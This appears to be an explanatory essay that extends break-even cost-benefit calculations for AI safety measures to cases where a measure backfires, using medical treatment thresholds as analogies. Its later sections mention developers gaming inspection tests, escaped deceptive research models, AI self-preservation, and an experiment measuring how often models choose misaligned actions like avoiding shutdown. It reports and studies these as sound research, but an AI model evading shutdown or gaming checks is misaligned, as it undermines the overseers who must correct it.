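# Counting the chance of harm in break-even calculations for AI risk interventions

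## What a break-even calculation is, and what it assumes about the measure

A break-even calculation finds how large an unknown quantity must be for an action to repay its cost. People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence use such calculations to judge protective measures, such as safety research or compulsory testing of new AI models. The unknown quantity is usually the probability of a catastrophe. *Catastrophe* can mean human extinction, or it can mean the irreversible loss of human control over AI, which is the subject of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The calculation gives a threshold, and the measure is worth its cost only if the probability is above it.

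### Expected value and the standard rule

The calculation rests on expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The American judge and law professor Richard Posner (2006) gives an example in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*. Suppose a tsunami like the one that struck the Indian Ocean in 2004 comes once a century on average and kills 250,000 people. The expected toll is then 2,500 deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody dies. Posner advises comparing a year's spending on protection with the annual figure rather than the full 250,000.

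A protective measure earns its keep by taking away part of the expected loss. Let p be the probability of catastrophe without the measure, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of the measure in the same units as L. Efficacy is the fraction of the catastrophe risk that the measure removes. The standard rule is to adopt the measure if

p × efficacy × L > C

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, use this rule to assess defences against hijackers, with "reduction in risk" as their name for efficacy. Solving for the probability at which the two sides are equal gives the break-even probability, p*:

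p* = C / (efficacy × L)

If a measure costs one ten-thousandth of the loss and has an efficacy of 10 percent, then p* is 0.0001 divided by 0.1, which is 0.001, or 0.1 percent. For a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, the measure costs $10 billion. At a probability of 0.1 percent, the expected loss is $100 billion, and removing a tenth of it saves $10 billion, which equals the cost of the measure. Efficacy here is the proportion of the existing risk that the measure removes, so an efficacy of 10 percent lowers the probability from 0.1 percent to 0.09 percent.

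Stewart and Mueller calculate the threshold and leave the decision-maker, with expert advice, to judge whether the real probability is higher. Their thresholds vary widely. Secondary barriers that block the way to the cockpit while its door is open would cost $13.5 million a year across the US fleet, and they would pay for themselves if an otherwise successful attack would occur more than once in 200 years. The Federal Air Marshal Service costs $1.2 billion a year and would need more than two such attacks every year to do the same.

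### Regulators and catastrophes

Regulators have long used break-even analysis when they know what a rule will cost but cannot quantify its benefits. In *The Limits of Quantification*, Cass Sunstein (2014), who had earlier run the White House office that reviews federal regulations, calls it the US government's standard practice in such cases. The official guidance, Circular A-4, tells agencies to ask how small the unquantified benefits could be before a rule yields no net benefit. The White House (2025) ordered the budget office to drop a 2023 rewrite of the circular and bring back the 2003 version.

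One of Sunstein's cases concerns wheelchair access to single-user toilets. For one type of room, the Department of Justice found that its rule's costs exceeded the monetized benefits by about $32.6 million a year. It also estimated that people with the relevant disabilities would use the improved rooms 677 million times a year. These users therefore had to value safety, independence and freedom from humiliation at just under five cents a visit for the rule to break even. An agency can judge that dignity is worth more than that without knowing its exact monetary value. The method works best in cases like this, and Sunstein acknowledges that it depends on having some floor or ceiling for the unknown quantity. Without one, an agency mostly learns from the threshold which information it lacks.

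Posner applies this kind of reasoning to the end of the world in the 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. Posner divides society's annual spending on averting a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, and treats the result as the annual probability of the disaster that the spending implies. Parson (2007) goes through the figures in *The Big One*, a review of the book. The world was spending about $4 million a year on the asteroid threat, and Posner put the loss from a strike by a two-kilometre asteroid at $3 quadrillion. The implied probability is about 1 in 800 million a year, while the estimated probability of such a strike was about 1 in 250,000. Posner concluded that the world should spend more.

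Parson accepts that conclusion but points out that the method ignores whether spending lowers the risk. If no available measure can reduce the probability of a catastrophe, the best amount to spend on reducing it is zero, however terrible it would be. In the notation above, Posner's ratio is C / L, which equals p* only when efficacy is 100 percent. In the asteroid case, the conclusion would still hold at an efficacy as low as 0.03 percent. It would fail at zero, and Parson remarks that nobody was then working on a way to deflect an asteroid once the telescopes had found it.

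### Why the method suits AI risk

Posner set superintelligent machines aside because he thought they would need decades of further scientific advance. They are now a main reason for doing these calculations, and the probability of disaster is the input people disagree about most. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 percent existential risk from AI over the next century, and a survey in which the median machine learning researcher estimated a 5 percent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) runs its model at 75 percent, the AI Futures Project's figure, and at 25 percent, the forecasting group Samotsvety's figure for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. At the low end, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses values of 1 percent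 to represent the views of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. These figures can't be meaningfully averaged because they refer to different events and periods.

A threshold makes it unnecessary to average people's probability estimates. If p* is 0.1 percent, someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 75 percent should both want the measure. Shulman and Thornley rely on this when they write that for their conclusions it "often suffices that the risks exceed some low value." The economist Charles Jones similarly argues in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that even a 1 percent probability would justify economically large action.

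The agreement holds only while the threshold is low, and the threshold depends on efficacy. With the cost still at one ten-thousandth of the loss, the break-even probability changes with efficacy as follows.

| Efficacy | Break-even probability (p*) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 100% |

At an efficacy of 0.1 percent, the threshold is in the middle of the published estimates of p, so whether the measure is worth its cost again depends on which estimate is right. At 0.01 percent, the measure is barely worth its cost even if catastrophe is certain.

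Much of the dispute about probability has therefore moved to the efficacy figure, for which there is even less evidence. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* states that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe in a given period. Some calculations avoid the problem by assuming complete success. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that, even on LeCun's low estimates, society would give up 10 percent or more of consumption each year to move from a world with risky AI to one in which a good outcome is certain. This figure is therefore the value of a perfect measure. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, is more careful and makes the case for heavy spending depend on how effective the spending is.

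### The assumption of a positive effect

An analyst who doubts an efficacy of 10 percent will usually try 1 percent, then 0.1 percent. This looks like caution, and about the size of the effect it is. But every number on that list is positive. Whoever enters one of them has already ruled out, without argument, that the measure makes catastrophe more likely. (A single positive figure could be an average from which the analyst has already subtracted the possible harm. Then the analyst needs to have estimated the harm.)

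Sunstein's examples show how easy it is to assume that a measure will reduce risk. One imagined agency wants to spend $600 million a year on a rule to stabilise the financial system. It says the rule will make a crisis less likely but cannot say by how much. Another proposes $900 million for better airport scanners and reasons that averting a single attack could repay the money. Both agencies treat the direction of the effect as known and only its size as unknown. That may be reasonable for a scanner, but it is much less obviously so for a rule that changes how every bank behaves.

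Stewart and Mueller's model of aviation security builds the assumption into its algebra. They treat security as a series of layers, such as passenger screening, the cockpit door and armed pilots. To find the chance that hijackers get past every layer, they multiply together the chances of getting past each one, which are one minus the probability that the layer stops the attack. Each of these terms lies between 0 and 1, so adding a layer can shrink the product or leave it unchanged, but can never increase it. Yet Stewart and Mueller also point out that if attackers slip into the cockpit while the door is open, the hardened door could then protect them from everyone outside. The equation cannot represent this effect, though they do warn that layers may interact and call their model a starting point.

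The omission can also be deliberate. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an essay written some years before its publication, NunoSempere (2026) tries to price AI safety work by estimating how much existential risk the whole AI safety community has removed. NunoSempere concedes that the community may have had negative value, perhaps by alerting unscrupulous people to how powerful AI could become, but counts only the positive part, on the ground that technical research is relatively harmless. The essay puts the reduction at between 0.01 and 2 percent, which gives a price of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion for each hundredth of a percentage point of risk. This wide range reflects uncertainty about the size of the benefit but excludes the possibility that the community did more harm than good.

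### Backfire, failure and wasted money

The calculation can account for harm only if efficacy can be negative. If p is 5 percent, an efficacy of 10 percent lowers it to 4.5 percent, and an efficacy of minus 10 percent raises it to 5.5 percent.

A measure backfires when it leaves the risk, or the total result, worse than doing nothing would have. The definition includes the total result because some measures reduce one danger but create another. For example, a licensing system might keep reckless companies from building dangerous models but also give its officials power that they then abuse. The cost of the measure does not count towards a backfire, because the calculation already subtracts it as C. If it did count, every unsuccessful measure would count as a backfire.

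A measure that fails does less damage than one that backfires. If a research grant produces nothing useful, its efficacy is zero and the funder loses only the grant. A backfire also adds expected harm, which grows with L. In the earlier example, the measure costs $10 billion and the catastrophe $100 trillion. The $10 billion is lost whether the measure fails or backfires, but a backfire that raises the probability of catastrophe from 5 to 5.5 percent also adds $500 billion of expected harm.

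People also call a measure harmful when they mean that the money could have done more good elsewhere. NunoSempere compares this to buying headphones. A good pair may be worth $6,000 or more to its owner in concentration and peace of mind, but it would be silly to pay that much when an excellent pair costs less than $500. NunoSempere cites a figure, attributed to the funder Open Philanthropy, that values removing a hundredth of a percentage point of existential risk at $20 billion, but also calculates that funders should eagerly take any opportunity to buy the same reduction for about $5.4 million. A project that achieved it for $1 billion would be a bargain by the first figure but might be a poor purchase by the second. A break-even calculation compares a measure with doing nothing, so a project that reduces risk at too high a price does not count as a backfire.

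### Efficacy as a distribution

Because nobody knows a measure's efficacy in advance, a probability distribution describes beliefs about it better than a single number does. The distribution assigns probabilities to the possible values, which can include both positive and negative ones.

Suppose a law requires outside inspectors to test every new AI model before release, and there are a hundred equally credible scenarios for what happens next (the numbers here are invented). In fifty, the inspectors find little that the developers had missed, and the risk hardly changes. In thirty-five, they catch dangerous models in time, and the risk falls by roughly a tenth. In the other fifteen, the risk rises by roughly a tenth, because a pass certificate makes everyone careless or because development moves to a country without inspectors. A graph of the reduction in risk would have a tall peak at zero,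 a large hump to its right and a smaller one to its left.

Someone who trusted these weights would put the chance of backfire at 15 percent but still expect the law to help, by about 2 percent of the risk on average. An analyst can therefore be clear about the direction of the expected effect even when the distribution spans zero. Sign uncertainty is the harder condition of not knowing whether the expected effect is positive or negative. Suppose a second, equally well-informed analyst gives thirty-five stories to the harmful side and fifteen to the helpful one, which makes the average minus 2 percent. If the evidence does not settle which analyst is right, the sign of the law's expected effect is unknown, even though both agree on every way the law could help or hurt.

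## Deriving the threshold when the measure can do harm

When a measure's efficacy can be negative, the break-even formula has to average over good and bad outcomes instead of using a single figure. The resulting threshold depends on the kind of harm. Harm is proportional if a backfire multiplies the existing risk, and added if a backfire creates a fixed amount of new risk regardless of the existing risk.

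### Proportional harm

Start with a measure that either helps or backfires. It backfires with probability q and adds a fraction h to the risk, which takes the probability of catastrophe from p to p(1 + h). It helps with probability 1 − q and removes a fraction g, which leaves p(1 − g). The expected probability of catastrophe with the measure in place is therefore

(1 − q) × p(1 − g) + q × p(1 + h)

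Multiplying this out gives p − p[(1 − q)g − qh]. The expression in square brackets is the fraction of the risk that the measure removes on average, which is its net efficacy, m:

m = (1 − q)g − qh

Adopting the measure lowers the probability of catastrophe by p × m, which is worth p × m × L. Setting this equal to the cost C and solving for p gives the new threshold:

p* = C / (mL)

This is the earlier formula with m in place of efficacy, and it holds only while m is positive. If m is zero, the measure costs money and on average changes nothing. If m is negative, the measure adds to the expected loss, and it adds more the larger p is. No probability of catastrophe justifies the measure in either case. When m is negative, a greater danger is a stronger reason to reject the measure, contrary to the common argument that almost any precaution against a great enough danger is worthwhile.

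The measure from the previous section costs one ten-thousandth of the loss and removes 10 percent of the risk when it works. If it is certain to work, p* is 0.1 percent. If it has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of adding 10 percent to the risk instead, its net efficacy is 0.7 × 10 percent minus 0.3 × 10 percent, or 4 percent, and p* rises to 0.25 percent.

When g and h are equal, m simplifies to (1 − 2q)g. The threshold is then 1 / (1 − 2q) times the threshold for certain success, regardless of the cost, the loss or the value of g. The last column below uses the same example measure.

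| Probability of backfire (q) | Net efficacy (m) | Threshold as a multiple of the figure for certain success | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 8% | 1.25 | 0.125% |
| 30% | 4% | 2.5 | 0.25% |
| 40% | 2% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 45% | 1% | 10 | 1% |
| 49% | 0.2% | 50 | 5% |
| 50% or more | zero or negative | none | none |

The threshold rises slowly when q is small. An analyst who overlooks a 10 percent chance of backfire gets a threshold that is a fifth too low, a trivial error compared with the disagreement about p. But the threshold doubles every time the gap between q and 50 percent halves, so an analyst who puts q at 40 percent when the right figure is 49 percent gets a threshold that is ten times too low.

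The 50 percent limit applies only when g and h are equal. In general, m reaches zero when (1 − q)g equals qh, which happens at q = g / (g + h). If a backfire would add three times as much risk as a success would remove, the limit is 25 percent, so a measure that will probably help can still be a bad idea. If a backfire would add only a third as much, the limit is 75 percent, and a measure can be a good idea even if it will probably backfire.

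The value of h also has an upper limit, because p(1 + h) cannot exceed 1. If p is 75 percent, a backfire can increase the existing risk by at most a third. The formulas assume that g, h and q are the same whether the true risk is high or low. If the measure works better or worse in more dangerous scenarios, a plain average gives the wrong answer. A later section deals with this.

### A chance of no effect

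Many measures will simply do nothing. Let z be the probability of that. The chance of helping is now 1 − q − z, and net efficacy becomes

m = (1 − q − z)g − qh

The inspection law in the previous section, with a 50 percent chance of no effect and a 15 percent chance of backfiring, had a net efficacy of 2 percent. If the law costs one ten-thousandth of the loss, p* is 0.5 percent, five times the 0.1 percent it would be if success were certain. If the law had the same 50 percent chance of no effect but could not backfire, p* would be 0.2 percent, only twice the figure for certain success.

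A chance of failure can raise the threshold as far as one likes, but it cannot change the sign of m. To see why, let r be the probability that the law backfires given that it has any effect at all, which is q / (1 − z), or 30 percent here. The formula for m then becomes

m = (1 − z) × [(1 − r)g − rh]

The factor 1 − z shrinks the bracket without making it negative. Critics of a policy often say that it probably won't do anything. That is a reason to want the policy to be cheap, but it doesn't affect whether the policy's expected effect is good or bad.

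### Added harm

Proportional harm suits a measure that changes how people handle an existing danger. A worthless safety certificate, for example, does little damage if the models it covers were never dangerous. Other measures create a new danger. If a laboratory trains deceptive AI models to study them, one could escape even if every commercial model were safe.

Let d be the new risk that a backfire creates, in percentage points. With probability 1 − q the measure lowers the probability of catastrophe by gp, and with probability q it raises it by d. The expected reduction is (1 − q)gp − qd, and the measure breaks even when

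[(1 − q)gp − qd] × L = C

Dividing by L, moving qd to the right and dividing by (1 − q)g gives

p* = (C/L + qd) / ((1 − q)g)

The expected harm, qd, is now added to the cost term in the numerator, which raises the threshold. If C/L stays at 0.0001, g at 10 percent and q at 30 percent, and a backfire adds 0.05 percentage points of risk, then qd is 0.00015. The numerator is 0.00025 and the denominator is 0.07, so p* is about 0.36 percent.

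With added harm, p* is still 0.00015 / 0.07, or about 0.21 percent, even if the measure is free, and below that threshold the measure creates more risk than it removes. With proportional harm, a free measure is worth adopting at every p as long as m is positive.

The next table compares the two kinds of harm for the same measure, with h at 10 percent in one column and d at 0.05 percentage points in the other. The cost of the measure equals 0.01 percentage points of risk.

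| Probability of catastrophe (p) | Expected reduction with proportional harm | Expected reduction with added harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.004 points | −0.008 points |
| 0.5% | 0.02 points | 0.02 points |
| 5% | 0.2 points | 0.335 points |

The columns agree at 0.5 percent, because a tenth of 0.5 percent is 0.05 percentage points. Added harm is the worse kind below that level and the milder kind above it.

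This matters when people with very different estimates of p try to agree on a measure. They at least agree on whether the measure makes the world safer if harm is proportional, but they may not if harm is added. For example, if d rises to half a percentage point, p* becomes about 2.3 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent should then oppose the measure, and someone who puts it at 5 percent should support it, even though they agree about everything the measure might do.

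A measure can also be justified when its possible harm is a fixed addition to the risk, even if proportional harm would rule it out. With a 50 percent chance of a proportional backfire as large as the benefit, no level of risk justifies the measure. If the measure instead has a 50 percent chance of adding 0.05 percentage points to the risk, the break-even threshold p* is 0.7 percent.

A backfire may do both kinds of harm, and then the two formulas combine:

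p* = (C/L + qd) / ((1 − q)g − qh)

There is a small inaccuracy in all this. A new danger makes a difference only if the original catastrophe would not have happened anyway, so the expected added harm is strictly qd(1 − p). With that correction, and no proportional harm, the threshold is

p* = (C/L + qd) / ((1 − q)g + qd)

In the example it is still about 0.36 percent. But for someone who puts p at 90 percent, only a tenth of the added harm counts.

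### The treatment threshold in medicine

Doctors have had a formula of this kind for half a century. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published it in 1975 for a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient without knowing whether the patient has the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it in terms of two quantities. B is how much a sick patient gains from treatment, and H is how much a healthy patient loses from it. If P is the probability of disease, treating is better when

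P × B > (1 − P) × H

and the two sides are equal when

P = H / (B + H) = 1 / (1 + B/H)

*Clinical decision theory* (Habbema, 1995) applies this to a patient who may have a clot in a deep vein. A patient with a clot has a 10 percent chance of dying without treatment and a 2 percent chance with anticoagulants, which hinder clotting, so B is 8 percentage points. The drugs cause fatal bleeding in 1 percent of patients who have no clot, so H is 1 point. The threshold is 1/9, or 11.1 percent. If the doctor knows only that the ratio of benefit to harm is between 15 to 1 and 5 to 1, the threshold is between about 6 and 17 percent, and the calculation can't determine whether to treat a patient whose chance of having a clot falls in that range.

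Habbema's example doesn't involve money. The harm to patients without the disease is enough to set a threshold, just as added harm is enough to set one for a free AI measure. When C is zero, the corrected formula for added harm becomes qd / ((1 − q)g + qd), which is Pauker and Kassirer's formula with (1 − q)g as B and qd as H.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer from the probability at which doctors treat how large they must think the benefit is relative to the harm. Some patients who may have a clot in the lung are allergic to the dye that the definitive test requires. According to Sox, in *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, many physicians would start anticoagulants in such a patient at a 5 to 10 percent chance of a clot. Those thresholds make sense if the benefit of treating a patient who has a clot is between nine and nineteen times the harm of treating one who doesn't.

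Pauker and Kassirer later added the option of testing first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for a risky test. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and test only in between. In Habbema's example, an X-ray of the veins shows for certain whether there is a clot but kills 0.2 percent of patients. It is worth doing when the probability of a clot is between 2.5 and 80 percent. Risky research into whether an AI danger is real has the same limits, since it can be worthwhile only where its result might change the decision.

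Preventive treatment is a closer comparison than treatment of a deep-vein clot, because an AI catastrophe is a future event that a measure is supposed to prevent, while the clot is either there or not when the doctor decides. For preventive treatment, Djulbegovic and colleagues divide the harm of treatment by the fraction of the risk that it removes, which is the added-harm formula at zero cost. One example is a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban in patients who had already had a clot. Another clot followed in 7.1 percent of patients on placebo and 1.3 percent of those on the drug, a relative reduction of 81.2 percent, but the drug raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. Dividing 4.8 by 81.2 gives a threshold of 5.9 percent.

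The classic formula gives 83 percent for the same trial, which no doctor would accept. The calculation counts the clots twice, once in the probability of disease and again in the benefit of treatment. An analyst calculating AI risk can easily make the same mistake. If a measure lowers the risk from 5 to 4.5 percent, its efficacy is 10 percent. An analyst who enters the drop of half a percentage point as the efficacy multiplies by p twice, because that drop already includes p. If C/L is 0.0001, this gives a threshold of 2 percent instead of the correct 0.1 percent.

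The 5.9 percent figure also assumes that a bleed is as bad as a clot. Most patients consider a bleed about three quarters as bad, which lowers the threshold to 4.4 percent. The same adjustment works when an AI measure could cause a different disaster from the one it is meant to prevent, such as officials abusing their licensing powers. The analyst multiplies d by the ratio of the new loss to L.

The harm a treatment adds is most likely to outweigh its benefit in patients at low risk from the disease. Glasziou (1995), in *An evidence based approach to individualising treatment*, looks at warfarin, an anticoagulant for people with an irregular heartbeat. It prevents about 73 percent of strokes, so its benefit grows with a patient's risk of stroke, while the risk of fatal bleeding in the brain stays roughly the same for everyone. If one death counts as much as four strokes, benefit and harm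 balance at a stroke risk of 2 to 3 percent a year. In one large trial programme, about 26 percent of the patients had none of the known risk factors, and Glasziou concludes that they gained nothing on balance, although the drug did very well overall. AI risk interventions apply to a single world, and people disagree about how high its risk is without them.

In the warfarin case the drug prevents one kind of event and causes another. Drugs that steady the heartbeat after a heart attack come closer to the AI problem, because they prevent deaths and also cause them. Boissel, Kahoul and colleagues (2013), in *Effect Model Law*, describe a line that Boissel and others had fitted to the published trials, relating the death rate over a year with the drug to the rate without it:

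treated risk = 0.56 × untreated risk + 5.3%

The drugs remove 44 percent of a patient's existing risk of death and add 5.3 percentage points to everyone's. Benefit and harm balance at an untreated risk of about 12 percent, where 0.44 times that risk equals 5.3 percentage points. Treatment would lower a 20 percent risk to 16.5 percent and raise a 5 percent risk to 8.1 percent. These estimates are rough, and moving the 5.3 points up or down by the stated margin of 2.6 points, with the 44 percent unchanged, puts the threshold anywhere from about 6 to 18 percent.

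Boissel and colleagues could separate the two effects only because the trials covered groups of patients with very different death rates. No such comparison exists for AI catastrophe, so an analyst has to use an account of how a measure would go wrong to decide whether its harm is proportional or added.

### The highest tolerable chance of backfire

Someone who already has an estimate of p can instead solve for the highest q at which the measure is still worth its cost. Medicine has a similar calculation. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) extends Pauker and Kassirer's model to treatments that sometimes fail. It uses the treatment's chance of success to derive the probability of illness at which to treat, and it also derives a threshold for the chance of success.

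For proportional harm, the measure breaks even when m equals C/(pL):

(1 − q)g − qh = C/(pL)

Collecting the terms in q gives g − q(g + h) = C/(pL), and therefore

q = (g − C/(pL)) / (g + h)

Suppose p is 5 percent, C/L is 0.0001, and g and h are both 10 percent. Then C/(pL) is 0.2 percent, and the highest tolerable q is 9.8 / 20, or 49 percent. If a backfire would add 30 percent to the risk instead of 10, the limit falls to 9.8 / 40, or 24.5 percent.

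For a measure this cheap, the probability of catastrophe hardly affects the answer. With g and h both at 10 percent, the limit is 45 percent for someone who puts p at 1 percent and just under 50 percent for someone who puts it at 75 percent. A 75-fold difference in p moves the limit by five percentage points, while a threefold difference in h moves it by about 25. People deciding whether such a measure is worthwhile would do better to argue about how it might backfire than about p.

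If the measure instead costs ten times as much and p is 1 percent, C/(pL) is 10 percent, which equals g, so the tolerable chance of backfire is zero.

With added harm, the same steps give

q = (gp − C/L) / (gp + d)

and here p matters a great deal even when the measure is cheap. With d at 0.05 percentage points and the original cost, the highest tolerable q is about 14 percent if p is 0.2 percent, 60 percent if p is 1 percent, and 89 percent if p is 5 percent.

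### Is a measure ever neutral?

Around 2011, users of the forum LessWrong argued about donations in a thread called *Is GiveWell.org the best charity (excluding SIAI)?* GiveWell evaluates charities, and SIAI was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One participant objected to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which tries to make nuclear war less likely, because nobody could tell whether its work lowered or raised the risk. Smaller arsenals, for instance, might persuade a leader that a first strike could succeed.

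Others replied that an intervention with a 1 percent chance of working and a 0.8 percent chance of backfiring is as good as one with a 0.2 percent chance of working and no chance of backfiring, if the benefit and the harm are the same size. The chance of backfiring cuts the intervention's value by a factor of five, which is a modest loss when the stakes are human extinction. Another commenter considered an intervention with a 0.2 percent chance of averting extinction. If it also has a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction, it keeps half its value, and it loses 99 percent of its value only when that chance reaches 0.198 percent. Above 0.2 percent, the intervention does harm on balance, and stopping it becomes a good way to reduce the risk. On this view, an intervention is neutral only if its chance of backfiring lies in a very narrow range, so it is nearly always worth either doing or preventing.

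The formulas above make it possible to say how narrow the range is. Suppose that preventing a measure always works and costs as much as the measure. Then neither doing it nor preventing it is worthwhile when m lies between −C/(pL) and C/(pL). In terms of q, the neutral band is centred on g / (g + h), and its width is

2C / (pL(g + h))

In the usual example with proportional harm and p at 5 percent, the band is narrow, running from 49 to 51 percent. It widens to 45 to 55 percent when p is 1 percent, and to 25 to 75 percent when p is 0.2 percent. When p is 0.1 percent, it covers every value of q. It also covers every value when p is 5 percent if g and h are each 0.1 percent. The argument therefore holds for cheap measures with sizeable effects on large risks, but fails for measures that barely affect the risk.

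Its second half is weaker than the first. Declining to fund a measure does not prevent it, because another funder may step in. A campaign against it costs money, may fail and can backfire, so it needs its own break-even calculation.

With added harm, the neutral value of q, gp / (gp + d), depends on p. If d is 0.05 percentage points, the neutral value is about 17 percent for someone who puts p at 0.1 percent, 67 percent for someone at 1 percent and 91 percent for someone at 5 percent. If all three agree that q is 50 percent, the first thinks the measure increases the risk and the other two think it reduces the risk.

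The critic of the Nuclear Threat Initiative used a similar argument to make an exception for SIAI. The critic argued that somebody would build advanced AI anyway, and probably build it badly, so an unfriendly AI from SIAI would not leave the world much worse off. In the corrected formula, this amounts to setting p close to 1, which makes the factor 1 − p small. The argument would not persuade anyone who thinks AI will probably turn out well.

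The same critic also asked to see the analysis that had produced a 1 percent chance of working and a 0.8 percent chance of backfiring, rather than the reverse. The critic would have taken either side of an even-money bet on the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and concluded that a donation had zero expected value. An opponent replied that 50 percent is also a very specific probability, and that the evidence is unlikely to balance exactly.

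Given a precise q, the opponent is right that a cheap measure against a large risk would come out neutral only by coincidence. But because the range of q that gives a neutral result is so narrow, a small error in q can reverse the result. Suppose the $10 billion measure addresses a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, with p at 5 percent and g and h at 10 percent. If q is 48 percent, the measure prevents $20 billion of expected loss, for a net gain of $10 billion. If q is 52 percent, it causes $20 billion of expected loss, for a net loss of $30 billion. Knowing that exact neutrality is unlikely doesn't help us tell whether q is 48 or 52 percent, and a later section covers what to do when no evidence can.

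## Finding the ways an AI safety measure could backfire

Before estimating the chance of a backfire, an analyst needs a list of the ways the measure could go wrong. The simplest way to make one is to write out each step of how the measure should work and ask how people and AI systems might react to it. Under the inspection law in the earlier example, a developer hands over a new model, inspectors test it, and the developer repairs any faults before release. But the developer might train the model to pass the inspectors' particular tests, or cut its own testing because the inspectors already test the model. Customers might give a certified model jobs they would not give an uncertified one.

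The list should cover three kinds of bad result. A measure can raise the risk it targets, raise a different risk, or work as intended but lead to a worse outcome than the one it prevented. The analyst should also look for unexpected benefits, because listing only harmful side effects makes every measure look bad.

The analyst then has to decide where each route to a backfire belongs in the formula. A quick test is to imagine a world in which AI would never have caused a catastrophe, so that p is zero. If the measure could cause one even there, the harm is added. Otherwise, it is proportional to p. The analyst should also note whether anyone has observed the route. For most of the routes below, people have observed only one link in the causal chain or have only argued that the chain exists.

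### The measure raises the risk it targets

Safety research can speed up AI development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, count this among the alignment techniques that have arguably been crucial to making AI useful and therefore commercially successful. That success attracts investment, which may bring dangerous systems before anyone is ready for them. The technique's usefulness is easy to observe, but we can only guess how long the same progress would have taken without it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that safety researchers report a technique's effect on general capabilities alongside its effect on safety. Such reports could still miss a technique that speeds up development only by making models easier to sell.

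Solving a safety problem can also backfire by speeding up deployment. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. They are unlikely to deploy an AI system while such a problem remains open, so solving it brings deployment forward and leaves less time to work on the problems they can't see. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing existential catastrophe, and that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it. A project that starts out helpful may even become harmful if its researchers make a hidden problem visible and then solve it while other problems remain hidden.

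The argument depends on leaders delaying deployment. One commenter doubted that they do, because the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok. If leaders deploy anyway, solving the visible problem helps and loses no time. However, in September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies supported slowing development so that safety work could catch up, though their support does not mean that development will slow. Dai also reports a counterargument from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training from human feedback, that researchers may have to solve some visible problems before they can solve the less visible ones.

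Developers may also take more risk because they feel protected. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking AI firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the danger grows with the gap. Both firms race if the danger at a given gap is low, hold back if it is high, and may do either in between.

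Better containment, which makes a given gap less dangerous, could therefore turn cautious firms into racing ones. For example, if danger is proportional to the gap, containment that halved the danger at every gap but led to racing that tripled the gap would raise the total danger by 50 percent. In the model, faster safety progress instead makes restraint easier to sustain. Restraint is harder to sustain when rivals learn of a firm's progress only after a delay. An inspection law that held back new models for months could lengthen that delay, unless it also made firms disclose what they had built.

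Some experimental evidence is relevant to measures that slow only one developer. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. The players were volunteers in a simplified game, so it is uncertain how far this applies to AI companies.

Measures that control AI by force might also backfire, though this worry is more speculative. In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that an AI's desire for self-preservation is more likely to lead to catastrophe if people constantly destroy and replace AI systems and frustrate their goals.

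### An experiment with text about misaligned AI

People who warn about dangerous AI often write about how it might lie or seize power, and developers train new models on that text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes models behave worse in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first model got ordinary web text, and the second got text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The third and fourth got ordinary text plus about 1 percent artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for the third model and well for the fourth.

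The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding a shutdown. They had written the artificial documents to match 2,671 of these scenarios and held back another 1,503 to see whether any effect carried over. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Matching questions | Held-back questions |
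|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about misaligned AI had a modest effect, which did not carry over to the held-back questions. After the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model trained on these documents did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But they also found that some ways of adding the documents, unlike the main one, caused an increase that persisted after the later training.

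Filtering had a larger effect, which suggests that ordinary discussion of AI makes models worse. But the filter removed science fiction and general talk about AI along with safety research, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from safety researchers' work. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones, and choosing between two written options is a crude test of behaviour.

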